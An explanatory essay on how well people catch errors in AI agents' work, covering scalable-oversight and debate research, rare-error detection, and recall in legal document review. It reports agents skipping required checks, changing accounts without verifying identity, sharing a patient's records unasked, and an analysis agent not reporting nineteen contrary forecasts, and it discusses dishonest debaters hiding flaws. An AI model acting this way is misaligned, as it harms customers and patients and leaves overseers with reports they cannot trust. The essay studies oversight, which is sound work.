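Sometimes a reviewer doesn't need to know that an agent skipped a step, because the result can be checked on its own. *Willful Disobedience* reports 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool its instructions required. In one, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, a sum any reviewer can repeat. Similarly, a reviewer doesn't need to know how many failed attempts came before a formal proof that a computer has checked.

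In a second case from that paper, an agent cancelled two duplicate flight bookings and told the customer so without looking up the bookings again, a step the plan required. Both cancellations had gone through, but cancellations sometimes fail without an error message, and the agent would have told the customer the same thing if one had failed. It therefore had less evidence for its statement than the customer would assume. A reviewer can still do the skipped check in the booking system, as long as this happens before the customer turns up for a flight.

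A correct result does not justify skipping an identity check. In seven runs, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying who was asking. If the person was the real customer, the account ended up as it should, but an impostor who made the same request would also have got the change. The check exists to stop the rare impostor, so even a hundred correct results with honest customers are almost no evidence that it is safe to leave out.

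A good outcome also doesn't excuse an agent that sends a patient's records to a clinic without asking. The patient may get a walking frame and be grateful, but the clinic now has records the patient never agreed to share. Breaking the rule is itself a harm here, and the result looks right only because the list of required outcomes didn't include privacy.

The 14% forecast is the hardest case for anyone who cares only about results, because nobody will know for a year whether it is right. When the manager decides about the warehouse, the only reason to believe the number is how the analysis agent arrived at it. Nineteen of the agent's twenty attempts produced forecasts of much slower growth, and the manager needs to know that before signing the lease.

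## How well people find errors in AI work

Anyone could find the wrong total on page 3 of the market report by adding up the column, but the manager may sign the report without doing so. Most experiments on how often people catch such errors come from research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of helping people judge work that they could not easily do or check themselves.

In the usual experiment, non-experts judge answers from an AI model that knows more about the subject than they do. Some get help, such as a critique written by a model. The researchers then compare the participants' judgements with those of experts or with known answers. They call this set-up sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'.

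### Early experiments

Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people chat with a model about exam questions and about stories that they could not read in full. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. It also reports that in an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022), people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw a model's critiques of it. CriticGPT, a critic model that McAleese and colleagues presented in 2024, did better than individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

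Another aid is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Debate should help if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. In several experiments, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser. However, the adviser in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this a weak baseline, because beating it mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one.

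Accuracy can also make a judge look more careful than they are. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would have scored over 90% without checking anything. They therefore propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth:

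advantage of truth = log(belief in a truthful agent) − log(belief in a lying agent)

If a judge assigns a probability of 80% to a truthful agent's answer and 60% to a lying agent's answer, the advantage is 0.29. The advantage is zero for a judge who believes every answer.

### When people know that the model is usually right

The manager knows what the report recommends before checking it, and probably knows that the pipeline's earlier reports were mostly fine. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in a similar position, telling them that a model was usually but not always right.

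In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they guessed an answer, asked GPT-3.5 about the question, then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that the model scored alone. Each participant faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, fewer than the 96 expected from coin tosses. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Questioning the model therefore led participants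 to the right answer in about one in five of the cases where it had been wrong. That share would probably be lower with a newer model that contradicts itself less.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Telling people about a possible bonus made no significant difference.

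These participants spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. In the second study, researchers paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, the freelancers read a detailed answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

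| Who or what answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Freelancers who saw the answer and the list | 73% |
| Ten people who saw nothing from GPT-4 | 73% |

Twenty minutes of checking per question therefore added nothing to the average score. On average, the freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong, and even among those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that people grew more confident in an answer's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. The manager could make the same mistake by trusting the €4,900 more after confirming that the yearbook exists and that three other prices from it are correct.

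The research had some value, since confidence rose less in the wrong answers than in the right ones. Experts judged that only about 40% of the items on GPT-4's lists were likely to help, so a better list might have worked. People differed a lot. Two of the ten who worked without AI got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 freelancers, while another two got 50% and 58%.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman's more hopeful experiment. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning, and it helps less as models become able to answer more of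 the questions people can. It does not explain the gains on questions about stories.

### Evidence helps more than a verdict

Jain and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and varied how much they saw of an AI fact-checker's output. The study used 1,918 sentences with known labels. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online who worked without help.

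However, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5% on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, while a majority vote of several people reached 71.3%. The researchers therefore gave these 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then showed different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

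| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No significant change | No significant change |

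People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Evidence alone was the only aid that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. A majority vote of people who saw the evidence reached an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

No person checked the 1,638 sentences where the AI was confident, and these contained about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes. A reviewer who checks only what an AI system flags as doubtful will miss such errors, however good the evidence is.

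The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were unaided.

*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) shows the same contrast between evidence and verdicts in testing video games for defects. When the AI's verdict was wrong, testers who saw it were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for testers working alone. But when the AI described the scene correctly and only its verdict was wrong, testers with the AI were right more often than those without it (51.7% against 37.0%), probably because they could use the description to overrule the verdict.

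Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which mammogram readers received suggestions from software, some of them deliberately wrong. Their accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

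### Checks that miss the fault

Few experiments have tested how people review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent fault, which broke a task requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. In two others the code failed those checks, and in the remaining two it was correct. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

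Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a recorded outcome (39%). The researchers also traced where each attempt stopped.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

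They fixed the remaining two by reading and editing the code directly.

Very few people skipped checking. People most often missed a fault because their checks could not have exposed it, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its code. In one task, a program that kept a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would seem sensible but not reveal the fault, while a test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a fault but did not understand what it meant.

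Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent fault. In 34 of 43 cases where they left one in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners resolved 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

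After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They resolved 51% of the silent faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They ran extra checks about as often in both halves, so the improvement came from choosing better checks, though some of it may be practice. Depending on the task, between 8% and 75% of participants caught the fault, so the 39% average is specific to these faults and is a poor guide to how many a reviewer would catch elsewhere.

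In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of three AI agents that together assess videos of teaching. The experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the agents reported something untrue, but only 40% of the false negatives, where the agents failed to report something true. False negatives resemble omissions, which give a reader less to react to.

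### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In all these experiments, someone knew where the error was. But a long argument can be wrong even though no one can identify the faulty step. Researchers call this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

Suppose a quick test shows that a 600-digit number is not prime, so it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no such factor below some number *X* and none between *X* and the square root. At least one of these claims must be false, but to know which, the opponent would have to find out where a factor lies, and this may be beyond any existing computer. The debater can then split each claim into further claims, and the opponent can still say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

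A person judging the debate cannot settle it by checking a few steps. If one step in a hundred is wrong, checking ten at random gives only a 10% chance of finding it. Rejecting every long argument with uncertain steps would not work either, because many correct arguments have them too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone trying to produce it.

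Debate saves the judge a lot of work when the debaters can locate the flaw. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI writes a large code change and another criticises it. The critic says that a function returns a wrong value, the first AI traces the calculation, and the critic objects to a single step that relies on a shared library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library the company has installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

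Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the critic's job to deal with flaws that nobody can locate. The first AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it cannot find the flaw itself, it cannot reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong, so the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities and win.

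They prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover does. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs twenty independent steps is not very stable. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has an 82% chance, but this falls to 36% if each step has a 95% chance. The conclusion's probability changes much less when the argument has several independent lines of support.

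However, the method rejects correct arguments that have no stable version. The result is also a mathematical one about idealised debaters, and nobody has yet shown that human judges do better with the method. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

A manager can apply the same rule without staging a debate. If the case for the warehouse depends on a long chain of uncertain estimates, failing to spot a mistake is a weak reason to approve it. The manager can then reasonably ask for separate evidence, such as orders from dealers.

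### Why people miss rare errors

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening experiment in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare.

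People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A manager who often finds wrong totals may therefore stay alert to them but still overlook a kind of error that comes up once in several years.

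People may miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people also typically make fewer false alarms when targets are rare, which fits this explanation. Another possible cause is drifting attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the thoughts of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

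Adding reviewers does not always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew how many cancerous cells to expect. When one image in ten showed such a cell, they missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability

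*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 70% this gives 78%, but for *p* = 48.9% it gives just over 48%. Voting reinforces the answer people already tend to give, which is often "nothing wrong here" when targets are rare.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that researchers tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success from mixing known targets into the search and then giving feedback, but the benefit for a particular target depended on how often it appeared among the known ones. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancerous cells when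 half of the images used for feedback contained one, even though only a fifth of the real images did.

A company could do something similar by planting known errors in some reports and telling the reviewer which ones they missed. It would have to plant several kinds of error, since practice at finding wrong totals may not help anyone notice a missing subsidy.

There is little direct evidence on how well people find errors in AI work. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly. When they had completed one correct task between the visible failure and the silent fault, they resolved 1 of 11. This suggests that a single success can make people less watchful, but the second figure comes from only six people.

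*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking AI output may become more expensive as models improve, because the remaining errors are rarer and harder to catch. It cites Bastani and Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with an AI system's accuracy. Better models can still leave fewer errors in approved work. In the baggage experiment, targets became fifty times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so missed targets per thousand bags fell by 92%. Higher volume can reverse such a gain. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency's error rate halves while applications triple, so it approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

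### How many alarms are right

Rare errors cause a second problem, even for a reviewer whose skill does not change. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong claims and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. If *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, the share of alarms that are right, or *precision*, is

precision = 0.80*w* / (0.80*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*))

The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

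| | 200 wrong | 50 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 160 | 40 | 8 |
| Correct claims flagged | 40 | about 48 | about 50 |
| Precision | 80% | 46% | 14% |
| Wrong claims approved | 40 | 10 | 2 |

The reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate are the same in every column. Precision falls because there are fewer wrong claims to find and more correct ones to flag by mistake. At the rates from *EduPanel* (44% of errors caught and 10% false alarms), precision would be 52% if 20% of the claims were wrong and 4% if 1% were wrong.

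Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that checks scans. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describes a program that detects 94% of unexpected blood clots in the lung and gives false alarms on 5% of scans without one. When 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of the program's alarms are false.

Flagging claims is still useful when precision is low, if the reviewer checks each flagged claim before asking for a correction. In the last column, checking the 58 or so flagged claims at ten minutes each would take just under ten hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But a reviewer who sends every flagged claim back for correction would ask the pipeline to change about 50 correct claims, which might introduce new errors.

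In practice, as errors become rarer, reviewers will probably flag a smaller share of both wrong and correct claims. If one claim in a hundred were wrong, and the reviewer caught 50% of wrong claims and flagged 1% of correct ones, a third of the flags would be right. The reviewer would look more reliable but would miss 50% of errors instead of 20%.

### From single answers to whole reports

In most of these experiments, people reviewed one question, sentence or function at a time, and errors were common. A quarter of the model's answers were wrong in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, and a third of the coding tasks had a silent fault. If only one claim in fifty is wrong in a real pipeline's reports, research on rare targets suggests that people will catch a smaller share of the errors.

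A manager reviewing a market report will also have less time for each claim than participants had in the study by Jain and colleagues. In the first round, unaided participants rated about 25 sentences an hour and were wrong about a quarter of them. A twelve-page report might contain 250 sentences, which would take ten hours to check at that pace. In half an hour, the manager could check about a dozen.

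The experiments also used errors that a capable reviewer could have found from the material available. A pipeline can also produce errors that leave no sign in the final output, such as the nineteen unreported forecasts. If half of all errors are detectable in the output and a reviewer catches 40% of those, the reviewer catches 20% of all errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch their errors. However, participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors even with the agent's steps on screen.

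The manager's one advantage over most of these participants is knowledge of the subject. The reanalysis of Bowman's data suggests that people help most when they have knowledge the model lacks.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and other AI agents on X-ray measurements. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the other agents' recorded errors. The agents also caught errors, often by reading code and logs, so the errors the person missed did not necessarily go undetected. The person's checks were useful because they tested whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

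## What legal document review shows about missed items

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute, a process called *discovery*. A large company may have to search millions of emails and files. If it misses some relevant ones, the gap is as hard to see as the missing subsidy notice, because the documents it hands over look the same either way. Researchers have measured such gaps since the 1980s.

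Document review usually takes several steps. Technicians collect the files and remove duplicates. A keyword search or a ranking program picks out the documents that are probably relevant, and lawyers read those. More senior lawyers then check some of the decisions before the company hands anything over. As in an agent pipeline, each step receives only what the previous one passed on.

Researchers measure both precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the process finds. Reading the selected documents is enough to estimate precision, but recall also depends on how many relevant documents were not selected.

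### Lawyers who thought they had found most of the documents

In 1985, Blair and Maron studied a case about a San Francisco commuter train that had failed to stop at the end of the line. Lawyers and search professionals looked for relevant documents in a collection of about 40,000. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found about 20%, as Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009) recount in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*.

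The searchers had not thought of all the words that people used for the same event. The train operator's side wrote about "the unfortunate incident", the victims' side about an "accident" or a "disaster", and others about a "problem" or a "difficulty". Someone who searches for "accident" finds many documents about one, so the search looks successful. The search agent for the market report could have made the same mistake by searching for "subsidy" when the term in the government notice was "purchase incentive".

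The searchers were overconfident because they judged a search by what it returned. People can still make this mistake, even though search software has improved a great deal since 1985.

### Half of the same documents

One solution is to have lawyers read everything. Verizon did this when the US Department of Justice examined its purchase of the telephone company MCI. Over about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million documents at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document.

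About two years later, Roitblat and colleagues had two teams of five experienced reviewers judge 5,000 of these documents again, without seeing the first decisions. Two companies also sorted the whole collection with their software. The table compares each team and each company with the original review.

| | Same decision as the original review | Share of the original review's relevant documents found again |
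|---|---|---|
| Team A | 75.6% | 48.8% |
| Team B | 72.0% | 53.9% |
| System C | 83.2% | 45.8% |
| System D | 83.6% | 52.7% |

Roitblat and colleagues conclude that software can reasonably replace human review, since the software agreed with the original review at least as well as people did. However, the first column is a weak test because the original review had marked only about 10% of the documents as relevant. A program that rejected every document would have agreed with it about 90% of the time. One of the systems had also learned partly from the new teams' decisions.

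The second column, which is more informative, shows that each team and each system found only about half of the documents the original lawyers had marked as relevant. The original lawyers made mistakes too, so the teams and systems didn't necessarily miss half of the truly relevant documents. When the two teams disagreed, a senior Verizon lawyer sided with Team A on 796 documents and Team B on 691, so neither team was clearly better.

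*Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) describes a larger comparison that had similar results. A company that wanted to hire a review firm had five firms and two groups of outside lawyers judge the same 28,209 documents. All seven teams received about three hours of training on the case and the same written instructions. The share of material they marked as relevant ranged from 23% to 54% across teams. They judged each email together with its attachments, and all seven made the same decision on 43% of these sets.

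Most of that agreement was about what to reject. Of the 7,960 sets that at least one team marked as relevant, all seven teams marked only 1,063, or 13%. The company had planned to judge the firms against one group of outside lawyers. It brought in the second group when the results were inconclusive, but in the end it trusted neither group as a standard and could not pick a winner.

### Differences of opinion or mistakes

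Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that most disagreements about relevance are mistakes rather than differences of opinion. If they are right, it makes sense to say that a reviewer missed something. They illustrate their argument with a game in which eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, picked out which of 25 letter Ts were taller than wide. A ruler would have settled every case, but the players gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

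*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) examines whether the documents that reviewers misjudge are mostly borderline. It uses data from TREC, a series of research contests sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009, law students and contract lawyers judged about 7,000 documents for each of seven mock requests. The competing teams could appeal decisions to a senior lawyer, who overturned 89% of those they appealed. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned decisions, expecting mostly borderline cases, but judged only about 5% of the documents to be arguable.

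Some of the mistakes were blatant. One request was for anything about destroying documents, and a contract lawyer rejected an email that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". Another was for anything about fantasy football, and a reviewer rejected a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues.

This evidence has limits. Grossman and Cormack made the judgements themselves, and Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the seven requests. When she rechecked ten of her most doubtful decisions on that request, she reversed three and called two arguable. The requests also came with detailed written guidelines, which make honest disagreement less likely.

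Real requests can be vaguer. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) is a study of experienced barristers in an Irish lawsuit over about $1 billion. Pairs of barristers with the same briefing agreed on 56% to 97% of documents, depending on the request. Some drifted from the instructions as they worked. In one group of four, three barristers were eventually marking 15% or fewer of their documents as relevant, while the fourth was still marking 97%.

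The disagreements were often large. For one request, pairs of reviewers using a four-point scale were at least two points apart on 20% of the documents. The researchers thought that many of the outlying reviewers were not strictly wrong but had come to understand the request differently. Solicitors who knew the case well disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

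So both explanations seem to be partly right, and how much each one explains seems to depend on how clearly someone has defined what to look for. This matters when counting a reviewer's errors, because the count requires an answer key that a person has to make.

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 relevant ones, and a perfect search finds exactly those. The person who makes the answer key recognises 80% of the relevant documents and wrongly marks 1% of the others as relevant. The key then lists 800 relevant documents and 990 irrelevant ones. Measured against this key, the perfect search found only 800 of 1,790 documents, a recall of 45%.

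Something like this may have happened at TREC. For four of the 2009 requests, the best teams' estimated recall rose from less than 20% to about 80% after the senior lawyers corrected the answer key. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) attributes the change to ordinary error rates among a huge number of irrelevant documents. Other researchers had attributed it to bias among the first reviewers. Under either explanation, measured recall can depend as much on the accuracy of the key as on the quality of the search.

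### People screening what a machine selected

Cormack and Grossman also tested having a program select documents and a person accept or reject each one, which is the arrangement that most resembles final review. The program ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant, learns from each of the person's decisions, and stops when few relevant documents seem to be left.

The study used a collection of 567,528 documents and 49 search topics. Three people had judged documents for each topic more than twenty years earlier. One person's judgements served as the answer key, and each of the other two sets was treated as a separate review, which gave two simulated reviews per topic and 98 in total.

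| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents a person would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Program's selection, with nothing rejected | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| Program's selection after one person's screening | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| Screening, plus a second person's view of disputed documents | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The program found nearly all the relevant documents, along with many irrelevant ones. Screening removed most of the irrelevant documents but also about four in ten of the relevant ones. A person who only accepts or rejects documents can't add any that the program missed, so screening can raise precision but not recall.

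The screened selection had almost the same recall as reading everything, which suggests that the reader's judgement limited recall. For one topic, the two reviewers would have found 34% and 59% of the relevant documents if they had read the entire collection. The program found relevant documents about equally well whichever reviewer it learned from.

The last row shows the result of having a second person check only the documents where the reviewer and the ranking disagreed, meaning high-ranked ones the reviewer had rejected and low-ranked ones the reviewer had accepted. This took only about 750 extra decisions per topic and raised recall by nine percentage points.

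The loss from screening is probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The answer key was itself another person's opinion, so some of the "lost" documents were only ones that people disagreed about. The reviewers' judgements were also made earlier, and people might decide differently when they know that a program has selected a document.

A second experiment avoided differences of opinion between reviewers by using only one. Roger Christman, a state archivist in Virginia, had sorted 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. More than two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions. His two decisions conflicted on 901 emails, which he then judged a third time. Of the emails he had picked as belonging in the archive in at least one of the first two rounds, he had picked only 60% in both.

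Christman's original review had an average recall of 95% and a precision of 83% over three sorting tasks, measured against his final decisions. The program with screening and second opinions would have reached 93% recall and 88% precision, and he would have read less than half as many emails. The difference in recall was not significant, so screening need not lower recall much when the reviewer is an expert who applies a consistent standard.

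### A dispute about lawyers who screen

*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) defends review by lawyers against an influential 2011 study, in which Grossman and Cormack found that the best technology-assisted reviews beat human reviewers. Grossman and Cormack picked the two most promising of eleven competing teams and compared them with first-pass reviewers who included volunteer law students. The teams could appeal against the reviewers' decisions, but the reviewers could not defend them. Across all the teams' entries, average recall was 41.4%, lower than the human reviewers' 59.3%, although precision was higher (51.3% against 31.7%). This criticism is fair as far as it goes. The 2011 study shows that some programs can beat some human reviews.

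Keeling and colleagues then report their own experiment on more than 10 million documents from a real case. A program ranked the documents, and the lawyers set a cut-off meant to capture 75% of the relevant ones. Lawyers read the documents above it. To check their work, subject experts judged a random sample of 1,602 documents without seeing the lawyers' decisions.

The lawyers had rejected 218 documents in the sample, and the experts found that 57 of these were relevant. The article reported that the lawyers' screening raised precision from 80.7% to 96.4% and lowered recall by only 2.7 percentage points.

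However, the article left out the experts' judgments of the 1,384 documents that the lawyers had accepted, which are needed to calculate precision. The 96.4% figure is instead the share of the sample that the lawyers had not wrongly rejected. Grossman and Cormack (2021) pointed out the error in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* and estimated the missing numbers. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues acknowledged the miscalculation in their reply, *Humans Against the Machines* (2021), and published the experts' full results.

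| | Original article | Critics' estimate | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision before screening | 80.7% | 80.7% | 77.8% |
| Precision after screening | 96.4% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Recall before screening | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall after screening | 72.3% | 71.7% | 71.6% |

In the corrected data, the lawyers removed 161 of 355 irrelevant documents (45%) and 57 of 1,247 relevant ones (4.6%). This loss of relevant documents is much smaller than in Cormack and Grossman's simulation. One likely reason is that most documents above the cut-off were relevant and the lawyers accepted 86% of what they read, whereas the simulated reviewers had to find relevant documents in sets that were 94% irrelevant. The experts had also written the lawyers' instructions, so both groups probably understood relevance the same way.

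Both sides' data therefore show that screening raised precision and lowered recall, but they differ on how much recall was lost. Keeling and colleagues argue that the trade is worthwhile because it kept hundreds of thousands of irrelevant and possibly sensitive documents out of the other side's hands. Their client would agree, but the other side might care more about the relevant documents it didn't get. If the 4.6% figure holds for the whole case, the lawyers wrongly rejected about 118,000 relevant documents.

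The experiment compares a program with the same program followed by lawyers, so it can't show that lawyers are better than programs at finding documents. It also covers only one case. Neither side is neutral, since the defenders of review by lawyers work for a law firm, a large company's legal department and a consultancy, and the critics invented a ranking method.

Keeling and colleagues report that, of 1,015 documents lawyers later used as exhibits when questioning witnesses, 42% had scored below 90 out of 100 in the program's ranking. The score measures how closely a document resembles other relevant ones, so an unusual document can score low even if it is the most important. Nobody tested whether lawyers would have ranked the exhibits higher. But recall counts every relevant document equally, so a process with 95% recall can still miss the one that decides the case.

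### Sampling the discard pile

To estimate how much a review has missed, someone has to look at the discarded documents. Suppose a company reviews 100,000 documents, hands over 8,000 and discards 92,000. A check of the 8,000 shows that 6,400 are relevant, so precision is 80%. Precision would be the same whether the discarded documents included 100 relevant ones or 10,000.

The company then draws 1,500 documents at random from the discard pile, and a lawyer finds that 15 of them, or 1%, are relevant. If the same share holds for the whole pile, the review missed about 920 relevant documents:

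recall = 6,400 / (6,400 + 920) ≈ 87%

The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, so the estimate is a range. With 95% confidence, between about 0.56% and 1.64% of the pile is relevant, which means 520 to 1,510 missed documents and a recall between 81% and 93%. Even 81% is above the 75% to 80% that Keeling and colleagues call appropriate for discovery. Volunteers in an earlier TREC contest read about 21.5 documents an hour. At that pace, reading the sample would take 70 hours, compared with almost 4,300 for the whole pile.

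This range accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled, and assumes that the lawyer judged every one correctly. If the lawyer recognised only 70% of relevant documents, the 15 found would imply about 21 in the sample, and recall would be 83%. If the lawyer instead wrongly marked 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant, those errors alone would produce about 15, and the review might have missed nothing. When relevant documents are this rare, a second opinion on each of the 15 is well worth the time.

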